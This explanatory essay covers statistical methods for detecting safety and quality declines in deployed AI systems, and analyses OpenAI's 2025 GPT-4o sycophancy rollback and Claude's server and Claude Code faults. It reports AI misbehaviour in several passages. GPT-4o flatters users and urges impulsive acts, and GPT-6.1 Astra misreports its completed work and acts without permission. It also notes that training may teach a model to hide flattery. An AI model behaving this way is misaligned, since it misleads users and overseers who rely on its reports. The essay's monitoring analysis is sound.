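# Detecting from small samples when a released AI system has become less safe

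## What counts as a decline, and what a small sample can show

Companies keep changing AI systems after they release them. The operator of a chatbot may replace the trained model behind it several times a year, rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, or move the service to cheaper hardware, while users see the same product name. Most of these changes improve the product or make no difference, but some make it worse, and a few make it less safe. For example, the chatbot might start to answer requests for help with fraud that it used to decline, or a filter might let through material that it used to block. Someone then has to decide, often from only a few dozen or a few hundred test results, whether the decline is real and large enough to justify withdrawing the change.

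A safety property is a measurable feature of a system's behaviour that is relevant to harm. The usual example is the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a language model (an AI system that produces text in reply to text) declines to fulfil. Degradation is a true fall in a capability or safety property relative to a baseline, which is either the earlier version or the measured state of the system at release. A test score only estimates the property. An unlucky choice of prompts, randomness in the model's answers or a marking error can lower the score when the property has not changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They ask whether the true accuracy of an altered model is lower than that of the baseline, and they count the software that runs the model as part of the baseline.

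Many operators have no baseline. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing baselines among the gaps that participants described, along with missing "deviation thresholds", the departures from the baseline that should trigger a review or a correction. Without a measurement from the time of release, a team can measure how often its system refuses today but can't tell whether that rate has changed since release.

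### Where a decline can come from

New weights are the most obvious source of change. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and further training aimed at one skill can weaken behaviour it learned earlier. Quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory and computing time, also alters the model, usually slightly.

Changing a model's instructions or tools can lower its refusal rate even when its weights stay the same. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared seven models that accept images as well as text, each with and without access to software tools, on three safety test sets. On one set, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 items only when it had no tools and 96 only when it had them. Models refused fewer items with tools in all 21 combinations of model and test set. Adding a tool to a released product may therefore make it less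 safe than the version the developer tested, even if nothing else changes.

The software that runs the model and passes requests to it can also cause variation, though less obviously. Models do their arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, and at that precision the order in which numbers are added can change the result. That order depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. As Kübler and colleagues explain, the same model can therefore answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove all randomness. *SafeStart* (2026) measured how far this can move a safety score. The paper is about cutting the cost of running mixture-of-experts models by activating fewer of their sub-networks. As a control, the researchers reran seven unmodified models four times with the prompts in a shuffled order. Across 84 comparisons, the share of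 harmful answers moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points, or 13 of the 472 requests, although the models had not changed. A difference of that size in a single comparison could therefore be just noise from the servers.

Inputs can change without any action by the company. New users arrive, old users find new phrasings, and a model that refused 95% of last year's dangerous requests may refuse a smaller share of this year's. An offline evaluation cannot detect this change because it tests the model on a fixed set of prompts outside live use. An online measurement, which is an estimate taken from live use, can detect it, but it combines the effects of changes in users and changes in the model version. Live cases also lack answer keys, and Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for them are often late, expensive or never available.

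The last source is outside the system. It is the grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an output passes or fails. For large volumes of text, the grader is usually another language model. If the grader changes, the score moves while the system stays the same. A team may then roll back a product that has not declined, or wrongly attribute a real decline to the grader, as Li (2026) describes in *Who Drifted*, a single-author preprint. Li's remedy is a set of anchors, items that people have labelled once and that never change. The current grader re-scores them at regular intervals, and the monitor tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. Because the items and labels are fixed, any change in the gap must come from the grader. When Li replaced one version of a commercial grading model with another, the method attributed the shift to the grader in all 60 runs.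 *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a similar check before a new grader scores anything that matters. If the new grader is only stricter or more lenient by a steady amount, the team can recalibrate it. If it ranks the outputs differently, the team has to score the old outputs again. If it no longer separates good outputs from bad ones, the team should not use it.

A grader that nobody has changed can stop agreeing with human judgement when the cases it sees change, a problem that *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. Old anchors cannot reveal this because they predate the change. Only fresh human labels on recent cases can, and operators find those the hardest to get.

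A harm rate depends not only on the model but also, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), on the procedure for provoking harmful output, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling. Testers can account for this by running the baseline version again next to the new one, on the same prompts, with the same grader and on the same servers. If the old version's score has dropped as well, the new weights did not cause the drop. A company can run this comparison as long as it keeps its old versions, but an outside tester can do so only while the company still offers them.

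### Responses and thresholds

The mildest response to a suspected decline is to investigate by running more tests while users keep the current version. A patch repairs the current version, for instance by adding an instruction or a filter. A rollback returns users to an earlier version or undoes a change. Reclassification moves the system to a different risk class, which changes the safeguards or permissions that apply to it, though the system itself may not change.

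The right response to a decline depends on its cause. A rollback undoes only the developer's own changes, so it fixes bad weights or a bad instruction. It does little when users have found a new way to phrase dangerous requests, and nothing when the grader has become stricter. Many organisations seem not to have settled in advance how they will respond. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly is unclear.

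A threshold triggers the response, and different kinds of threshold can give different results on the same data. An absolute floor sets the lowest acceptable value, such as a refusal rate of 85%. A maximum drop, or margin, sets how far the system may fall below its baseline, and it means little unless someone fixes it before seeing the data. Li's monitor, for example, tolerates a quality score 0.05 below the baseline on a scale from 0 to 1. A significance level sets how surprising the data must be, assuming nothing has changed, before the team concludes that something has. Some rules respond to a single event, such as one confirmed case in which the system gave usable instructions for a weapon.

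Suppose a baseline version refuses 95 of 100 dangerous prompts and a new version refuses 90. The new version meets a floor of 85%, but its 5-point drop exceeds a margin of 3 points. The difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. Whether a single-event rule applies depends on what the new version said in the ten answers that were not refusals. The result under the floor also depends on how the floor is applied, because 90 refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 94% (author's arithmetic). The new version passes if only the observed rate must be above 85%, but fails if the whole range must be.

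Each kind also has its own weakness. A floor allows a system that starts at 99% to lose 14 points without any response. A maximum drop measured from the previous version allows ten successive losses of one point each, which is a reason to measure from the state at release. A significance level ignores the size of a fall, so a trivial fall becomes significant with enough data (Kübler and colleagues could confirm falls in accuracy of 0.3%), and a serious one does not when there is little data. A single event is different because one reproduced failure proves that the system is capable of that failure, while no number of passes could prove it incapable. But one failure gives hardly any information about whether failures have become more frequent.

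### The statistics of a pass rate

Suppose that a system passes a share p of n test prompts. If the prompts are independent draws from some larger population of possible prompts, chance alone will make p vary from one draw to the next, and the standard error measures by how much:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 95 refusals in 100, this gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from 90.7% to 99.3%. This is a range of true rates compatible with the data, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to apply these long-established textbook methods to language-model evaluations when most developers published scores without error bars, and much of the later work builds on that paper.

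Miller's main warning is that test questions are often not independent, because many test sets contain groups of related questions that tend to pass or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, he found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Safety tests have the same weakness when they reword one dangerous request several ways or sample several answers to each request. Four answers to each of 50 requests give less information than one answer to each of 200 separate requests, and sometimes hardly more than one answer to each of 50.

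Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen for the test. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure for a decision about safety, since real users will not limit themselves to the prompts in the test.

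The interval above also relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approaches a bell-shaped normal distribution as the number of draws grows. The approximation is poor when there are few draws or the rate is near 0 or 1. If the true refusal rate is 95%, for example, 100 prompts produce five failures on average. The count can fall at most five below that average but can rise more than five above it, so its distribution is lopsided. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few failures gives an interval that is both too high and too narrow. If the sample contains no failures, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the true rate were known exactly.

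Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters. They drew true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated test results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also contained the true rate too rarely. The 92.5% is an average over all pass rates, and safety scores fall near the end of the range, where the standard interval does worse. At a true refusal rate of 95%, the standard interval from 100 prompts contains the true rate only about 88% of the time (author's arithmetic, from the binomial distribution).

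Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed one. For 95 refusals in 100 it runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, so its lower limit is below the standard interval's. When the true rate is 95%, the interval contains it about 97% of the time (author's arithmetic). This criticism is compatible with Miller's formulas, because Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but a team with 60 refusal prompts should use the Wilson interval.

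To compare two versions on separate sets of prompts, one takes the difference between their pass rates, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For 95 against 90 refusals in 100, the difference is 5 points with a standard error of 3.7. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −2 to +12 points, so the data allow for a slight improvement and also for a disaster. (If both versions answer the same prompts, a paired comparison removes part of this noise.)

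A test of such a difference can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is concluding that a system has degraded when it has not, and a miss is failing to detect a real degradation. The significance level limits the false-alarm rate, by convention to 5%. Kübler and colleagues use this figure but attach no deeper meaning to it. The limit holds only for a single look at the data. A team that looks after every new result needs a sequential test, which controls the false-alarm rate however often the team checks. Power is the probability that a test detects a degradation of a stated size, so the miss rate is one minus the power. High power is not automatic. It depends on the number of prompts, and a team that never calculates it can run a test that would miss most of the declines it cares about.

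### How many prompts it takes

In the following example all the figures are the author's arithmetic. A model's refusal rate truly falls from 95% to 90%, which doubles the share of dangerous requests that get through. The team tests each version on its own sample of prompts, counts only falls (a one-sided test), accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing. The normal distribution supplies the constants 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%, and the number of prompts per version is

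n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 340

With 100 prompts per version, the power is about 38%, because an observed fall must exceed about 6 points to be significant and the true fall is 5. The test therefore detects the decline only when chance makes it look larger than it is. The sample-size formula uses the same normal approximation that fails in small samples, and the usual correction raises the required number of prompts per version from 340 to about 380.

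| True refusal rate, old and new version | Prompts per version for 80% power | Power with 100 prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | about 110 | 77% |
| 95% and 90% | about 340 | 38% |
| 95% and 92% | about 830 | 22% |
| 95% and 94% | about 6,400 | 9% |

The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the fall gets smaller, because the formula squares the size of the fall. In the last row, a fall one fifth as large needs roughly nineteen times as many prompts. A hundred prompts per version are enough to detect a collapse but nearly useless for detecting a loss of one point, because the chance of an alarm is then little higher than the 5% that a test with no information would give.

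Miller gives an example with a similar order of magnitude. He needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points with a paired, two-sided test, and he advises people writing new tests to include at least 1,000. Where new questions are expensive, he suggests asking each one several times. In another of his examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition also helps when measuring refusals, because models do not always treat the same request the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested prompts on the model Llama 3.1 8B under twenty different settings and found that a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and three answers matched it 95% of the time. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall rate, so this inconsistency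 affects an average less than the verdict on any one prompt. Repetition cannot make up for having too few different prompts.

*Phantom Gains* (August 2026) reports a test of ten prompts on which a model's refusal rate fell by 10 points during self-training, which would have fitted earlier reports that such training erodes safety. With ten prompts, a 10-point drop is a single refusal, which is no good reason to believe in a decline. The researchers enlarged the test to 50 prompts with four answers each, found that the effect did not hold up, and called it a phantom. But by their own calculation, the larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so it gave no good reason to rule out a decline of about 10.

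### When a rollback is worth its cost

A significance test limits one kind of error, and it does so without regard to what either kind costs. The person who decides on a rollback does have to consider the costs. Let C be the cost of a needless rollback: the engineering work, the disruption, and the improvements that users lose. Let H be the harm that a justified rollback avoids, after subtracting what that rollback costs. If P is the probability that the new version has degraded, then rolling back has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C, and keeping the new version has an expected cost of P × H. Rolling back is the better choice when P × H exceeds (1 − P) × C, which rearranges to

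P > C / (C + H)

If H is nine times C, the threshold is 10%, because one bad version in ten would do as much damage as nine needless rollbacks. Above that threshold, it is right to roll back even a version that is probably fine. The threshold is 50% if H and C are equal, and it can exceed 90% if a rollback is very disruptive and the fault is trivial.

P is the probability that the system has degraded, whereas the test's p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if nothing has changed. Calculating P from the test data requires a starting estimate of the probability of degradation. Kaur uses the standard calculation for safety tests, multiplying the odds of degradation before the test by a likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system has degraded, divided by its probability if it has not.

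This reasoning can be applied to the test with 100 prompts per version, assuming for simplicity that the refusal rate has either fallen by 5 points or stayed the same (the figures are again the author's arithmetic). A result that is not significant has a probability of 62% if the rate fell and 95% if it stayed the same. The ratio is 0.65, which is weak evidence of safety. If one in five updates of this kind has caused such a fall in the past, this result lowers the probability of degradation from 20% to 14%. That is still above the 10% threshold, so the team should roll back even though the result was not significant. If only one update in a hundred has caused such a fall, a significant result, which has a ratio of 7.7, raises the probability from 1% to about 7%. That is below the threshold, so the team should leave the new version in place for now even though the result was significant.

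The rule's inputs are hard to estimate. Few companies have a long enough record of past updates to supply the starting estimate, and C and H are rarely measured in the same unit, since C is engineering time and annoyed customers, while H may be injury to people who never used the product. H also grows with the size of the decline, so a fuller calculation would weight the harm at each possible size by its probability. Even rough numbers are useful, though, because they make people state an assumption that is left unstated when they use only a 5% significance level. If a test has 38% power to detect a doubling of failures, anyone who requires a significant result before rolling back accepts a 62% chance of missing that doubling, even if they would not have agreed to that figure.

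The rule also considers only two actions, but the team could investigate before choosing between them. More testing makes sense if the result could change the decision and will arrive before much harm is done. In the example, going from 100 to 340 prompts per version lowers the likelihood ratio of a non-significant result from 0.65 to 0.21. Such a result would then reduce the probability of degradation from 20% to 5%, rather than to 14%, which is low enough to keep the new version. The team can wait for the extra prompts if they take an afternoon. If they need weeks of human labelling, it can roll back at once and restore the new version if the results are good.

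## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update four days later. It had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no pass rate or threshold to guide its decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the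 service stable.

The updated model flattered users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI accepted that this raised safety concerns. OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 500 million in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback.

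### What the checks showed before the release

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover personality as well as skills such as maths and coding. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as a person who wants an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI also measured false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to block releases.

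OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. In such tests, it compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

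The only warning came from what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length before each release. Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI says that the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the fault before the release.

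OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022.

### How separate improvements can add up to a fault

In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

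To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose that the main reward subtracts one point from a flattering response and that each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With any one change, a flattering response still has a net score of -0.6, so a test of that change finds nothing wrong. With all three, the net score is +0.2, and the training begins to favour flattery. Only a test of the combined model can reveal the problem. OpenAI did test the combined model, but not for sycophancy. Its account also doesn't include an experiment that separates the changes, so how much the thumbs data contributed remains uncertain.

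That approval can favour agreement over truth is better established. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Let A be 1 if a response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the reward for the response. When the training is light, the share of endorsing responses changes by approximately

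change in share ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

Here β is the strength of the training, and Cov(A, r) is the covariance between endorsement and reward among the model's responses before training. The covariance is positive if endorsements receive more reward on average than corrections. Training then makes endorsements more common, whereas it makes them rarer if corrections receive more.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the first condition holds, using factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or an unfounded doubt. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and fell on the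 others. The experiment did not use OpenAI's reward models, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how much of the April fault the mechanism explains.

OpenAI selected its version in the same way. Its engineers had created many candidates and tested a handful with users, and HH stood out for how much users liked it and how likely they were to come back daily. Users' thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model and were now used to help evaluate it. Any bias towards flattery in the ratings would affect both training and the test, so the A/B result was not an independent check.

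### Why a larger test would have missed it

OpenAI's A/B test involved a small number of users, which makes it tempting to blame the sample size. But the numbers were probably right about what they measured. The error in treating approval as a measure of good behaviour has two parts, if both are put on one scale:

total error = (measured approval − true approval) + (true approval − true quality)

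The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is validity error, the gap between what the metric measures and what the decision depends on. It stays the same however many users take part. Suppose users prefer the new version in 55% of side-by-side comparisons. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%, and with 100,000 it runs from 54.7% to 55.3% (author's arithmetic). The larger test would have made OpenAI almost certain that users liked the update, which would have strengthened the case for releasing it.

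Users can't easily correct for this. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarises a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. A thumbs-up from such a user accurately reflects satisfaction but is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

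A small test of whether the model endorsed bad plans would have been far more useful. If the old version endorsed 10% of plainly bad plans proposed by users and the new one endorsed 40%, about 30 prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level (author's arithmetic, with the correction for small samples). The true rates for April are unknown, and a smaller difference would need more prompts. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but he also asks what they would have shown. For instance, a model that praised bad business plans might have passed a test that only counted agreement with false claims.

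### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination (false statements presented as fact), deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release. It said it would block releases based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

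OpenAI tested its next main model, GPT-5, for sycophancy before releasing it in August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives the most recent GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of messages and GPT-5's fast version a score of 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also examined a random sample of responses from early A/B tests of GPT-5 and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This second measurement provides what was missing in April, when OpenAI's A/B tests recorded whether users liked the responses but had no adequate signal for sycophancy. However, the section on sycophancy gives no sample sizes, error margins or score for the withdrawn version, so it can't settle Adler's question.

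OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against one visible behaviour may teach a model to hide it. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data carries a similar risk. If the grader in the test misses the same flattery as the grader in training, a good score partly results from the training method.

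OpenAI extended the practice to smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers a 3 October change meant to improve responses to people in distress, and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added tests for users under 18. These documents show that OpenAI measured more, but not that it was willing to stop a release. The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

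The best evidence of a block is from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks largely on its own. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it completed difficult tasks better than earlier models, but was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within the permitted scope and keeping it from giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily. OpenAI therefore stopped a more capable model over its behaviour, and deception was on the list from 2025. But the model had also done badly in tests of alignment, which means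 how well it does what people want, and the decision followed a summer of publicised incidents with AI agents, so the case doesn't show that testers' impressions alone would have been enough.

A month later, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI released an update despite having measured declines. The update was meant to make GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety addendum, reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on MentalHealthBench, a test of responses to mental-health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for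 the fall runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points (author's arithmetic), so the fall is significant at the usual 5% level but could be small.

It is impossible to judge whether this broke OpenAI's 2025 promise to consider hallucination as a reason to block a release, because OpenAI had not said publicly how large a decline it would accept. It may reasonably have decided that less flattery was worth some extra errors. But according to the specialist site Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's announcement contained no comparative results on flattery, so the public had figures for the errors but not for the change in flattery.

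### Should a tester's unease be enough?

Testers' impressions are a questionable reason to stop a release, because testers differ in taste, may dislike any change to a familiar product, and can't show others what they felt. The April case also looks more convincing in hindsight than it should, because OpenAI describes an occasion when the testers were right but doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

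That missing record matters more than the vagueness of the feeling. Suppose testers are uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, and one update in ten is bad. Their unease raises the probability that an update is bad from 10% to 25% (author's arithmetic). Under the cost rule for rollbacks, that justifies holding the update if the harm avoided is more than three times the cost of the delay. If testers are also uneasy about 60% of good updates, their opinion adds no information. A company can find out how informative their unease is by recording their verdicts before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

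Defenders of a qualitative veto can reply that it doesn't need to be very accurate, because a rollback is easy and reversible. This was largely true in April 2025. OpenAI still had the earlier version and restored it in about a day, and holding the update back would have been even easier. Harm from a bad update is harder to reverse, since a rollback can't undo a decision that someone made on bad advice.

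In April, OpenAI rolled users back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH, the April update, with the version just before it would have understated the decline, because part of it had already happened.

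A model becomes harder to withdraw as users get attached to it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how some users felt they had lost a companion when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days, the company promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it did not retire the model until 13 February 2026. By then, a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides and other harm among ChatGPT users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which also reports that one man credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide.

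The case for a veto is therefore strongest before a release and in the first days after it. At that stage, testers' unease can justify a short delay, even without proof that the model has become worse, while someone turns their complaint into a few dozen prompts and runs them on both versions.

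## Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested the quality of its models' work, but users noticed a decline before its tests detected it in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Both declines were in capability, mostly in programming, rather than safety. The detection problem is the same, because a success rate on coding tasks and a refusal rate are both averages over a sample. A fault limited to a few servers or a few kinds of conversation can do great damage there and hardly change either average. A safety fault would be harder to notice from complaints, because people who get the dangerous answer they asked for, unlike programmers who get bad code, have no reason to complain.

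### Three server faults in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers unintentionally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

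Two more faults began in late August. From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. On 26 August, new code for choosing each next word exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. The error sometimes excluded the most probable word. Anthropic had deleted an older workaround that had been hiding the error, because it believed it had solved the underlying problem. Whether the error occurred depended on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

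The routing fault looks more widespread when measured by users than by requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because users send many messages, a fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of people. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, someone who sends 36 requests has a 30% chance of encountering it (author's arithmetic). The routing fault was not random, because follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others got none.

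Anthropic normally checks changes to its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases the changes to small "canary" groups first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic blamed noisy evaluations and said that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

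Anthropic never managed to reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the new code there too. That was sound under the rule for rollbacks, because the company had confirmed the fault on another model, which made it quite likely to affect Sonnet 4, and the permanent fix reduced efficiency only slightly.

### How an average hides a local fault

When a fault affects only part of the traffic, the unaffected part dilutes it:

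fall in the average = share of sessions affected × fall in those sessions

Suppose that Claude completes 80% of tasks and a fault cuts this to 50% in 5% of sessions. The average falls by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, to 78.5%. A team needs about 9,000 sessions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If it tests only the affected kind of session, it needs about 35 per version. Users in the affected 5% could therefore be right that the product had become much worse even though the developer's average had hardly changed. (The figures in this example and the next two paragraphs are the author's arithmetic.)

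The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score could have fallen by no more than 0.8 points, and a test of 100 random requests would have had a 45% chance of including no misrouted ones. At the fault's peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would have lowered the average twenty times as much.

Testers seldom know in advance which sessions a fault will affect, but they can divide sessions into kinds and test each kind separately. With twenty kinds, twenty tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by twenty, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps that chance to at most 5% but raises the requirement from 35 sessions of each kind to about 67. The total is about 1,300 sessions per version, roughly a seventh of the 9,000 needed to detect the fault in the average.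 This reduction depends on testers choosing the right kinds, which for a refusal test might include long conversations, less common languages and use with software tools.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products. The models' weights and the servers were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes.

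| Change | Dates in 2026 | Sessions affected | Result of Anthropic's checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Those on the default setting | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Those left idle for over an hour | No fault found |
| Word limit in the instructions | 16 to 20 April | Those using the three newest models | No regression in several weeks |

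Reasoning effort determines how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. The company had measured a small decline in quality and judged it worth the gain in speed, so this was not a failure of detection. Users disagreed with that judgment. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and in April the company changed it back to high.

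The caching bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's pause by deleting the older reasoning once, but the program deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. An automated test that runs each task without a break would never have triggered the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

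The word limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a program) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic felt confident about it after multiple weeks of testing. But more data help only if the test can detect the fault, as was also the case with OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

### Overlapping changes and ablation

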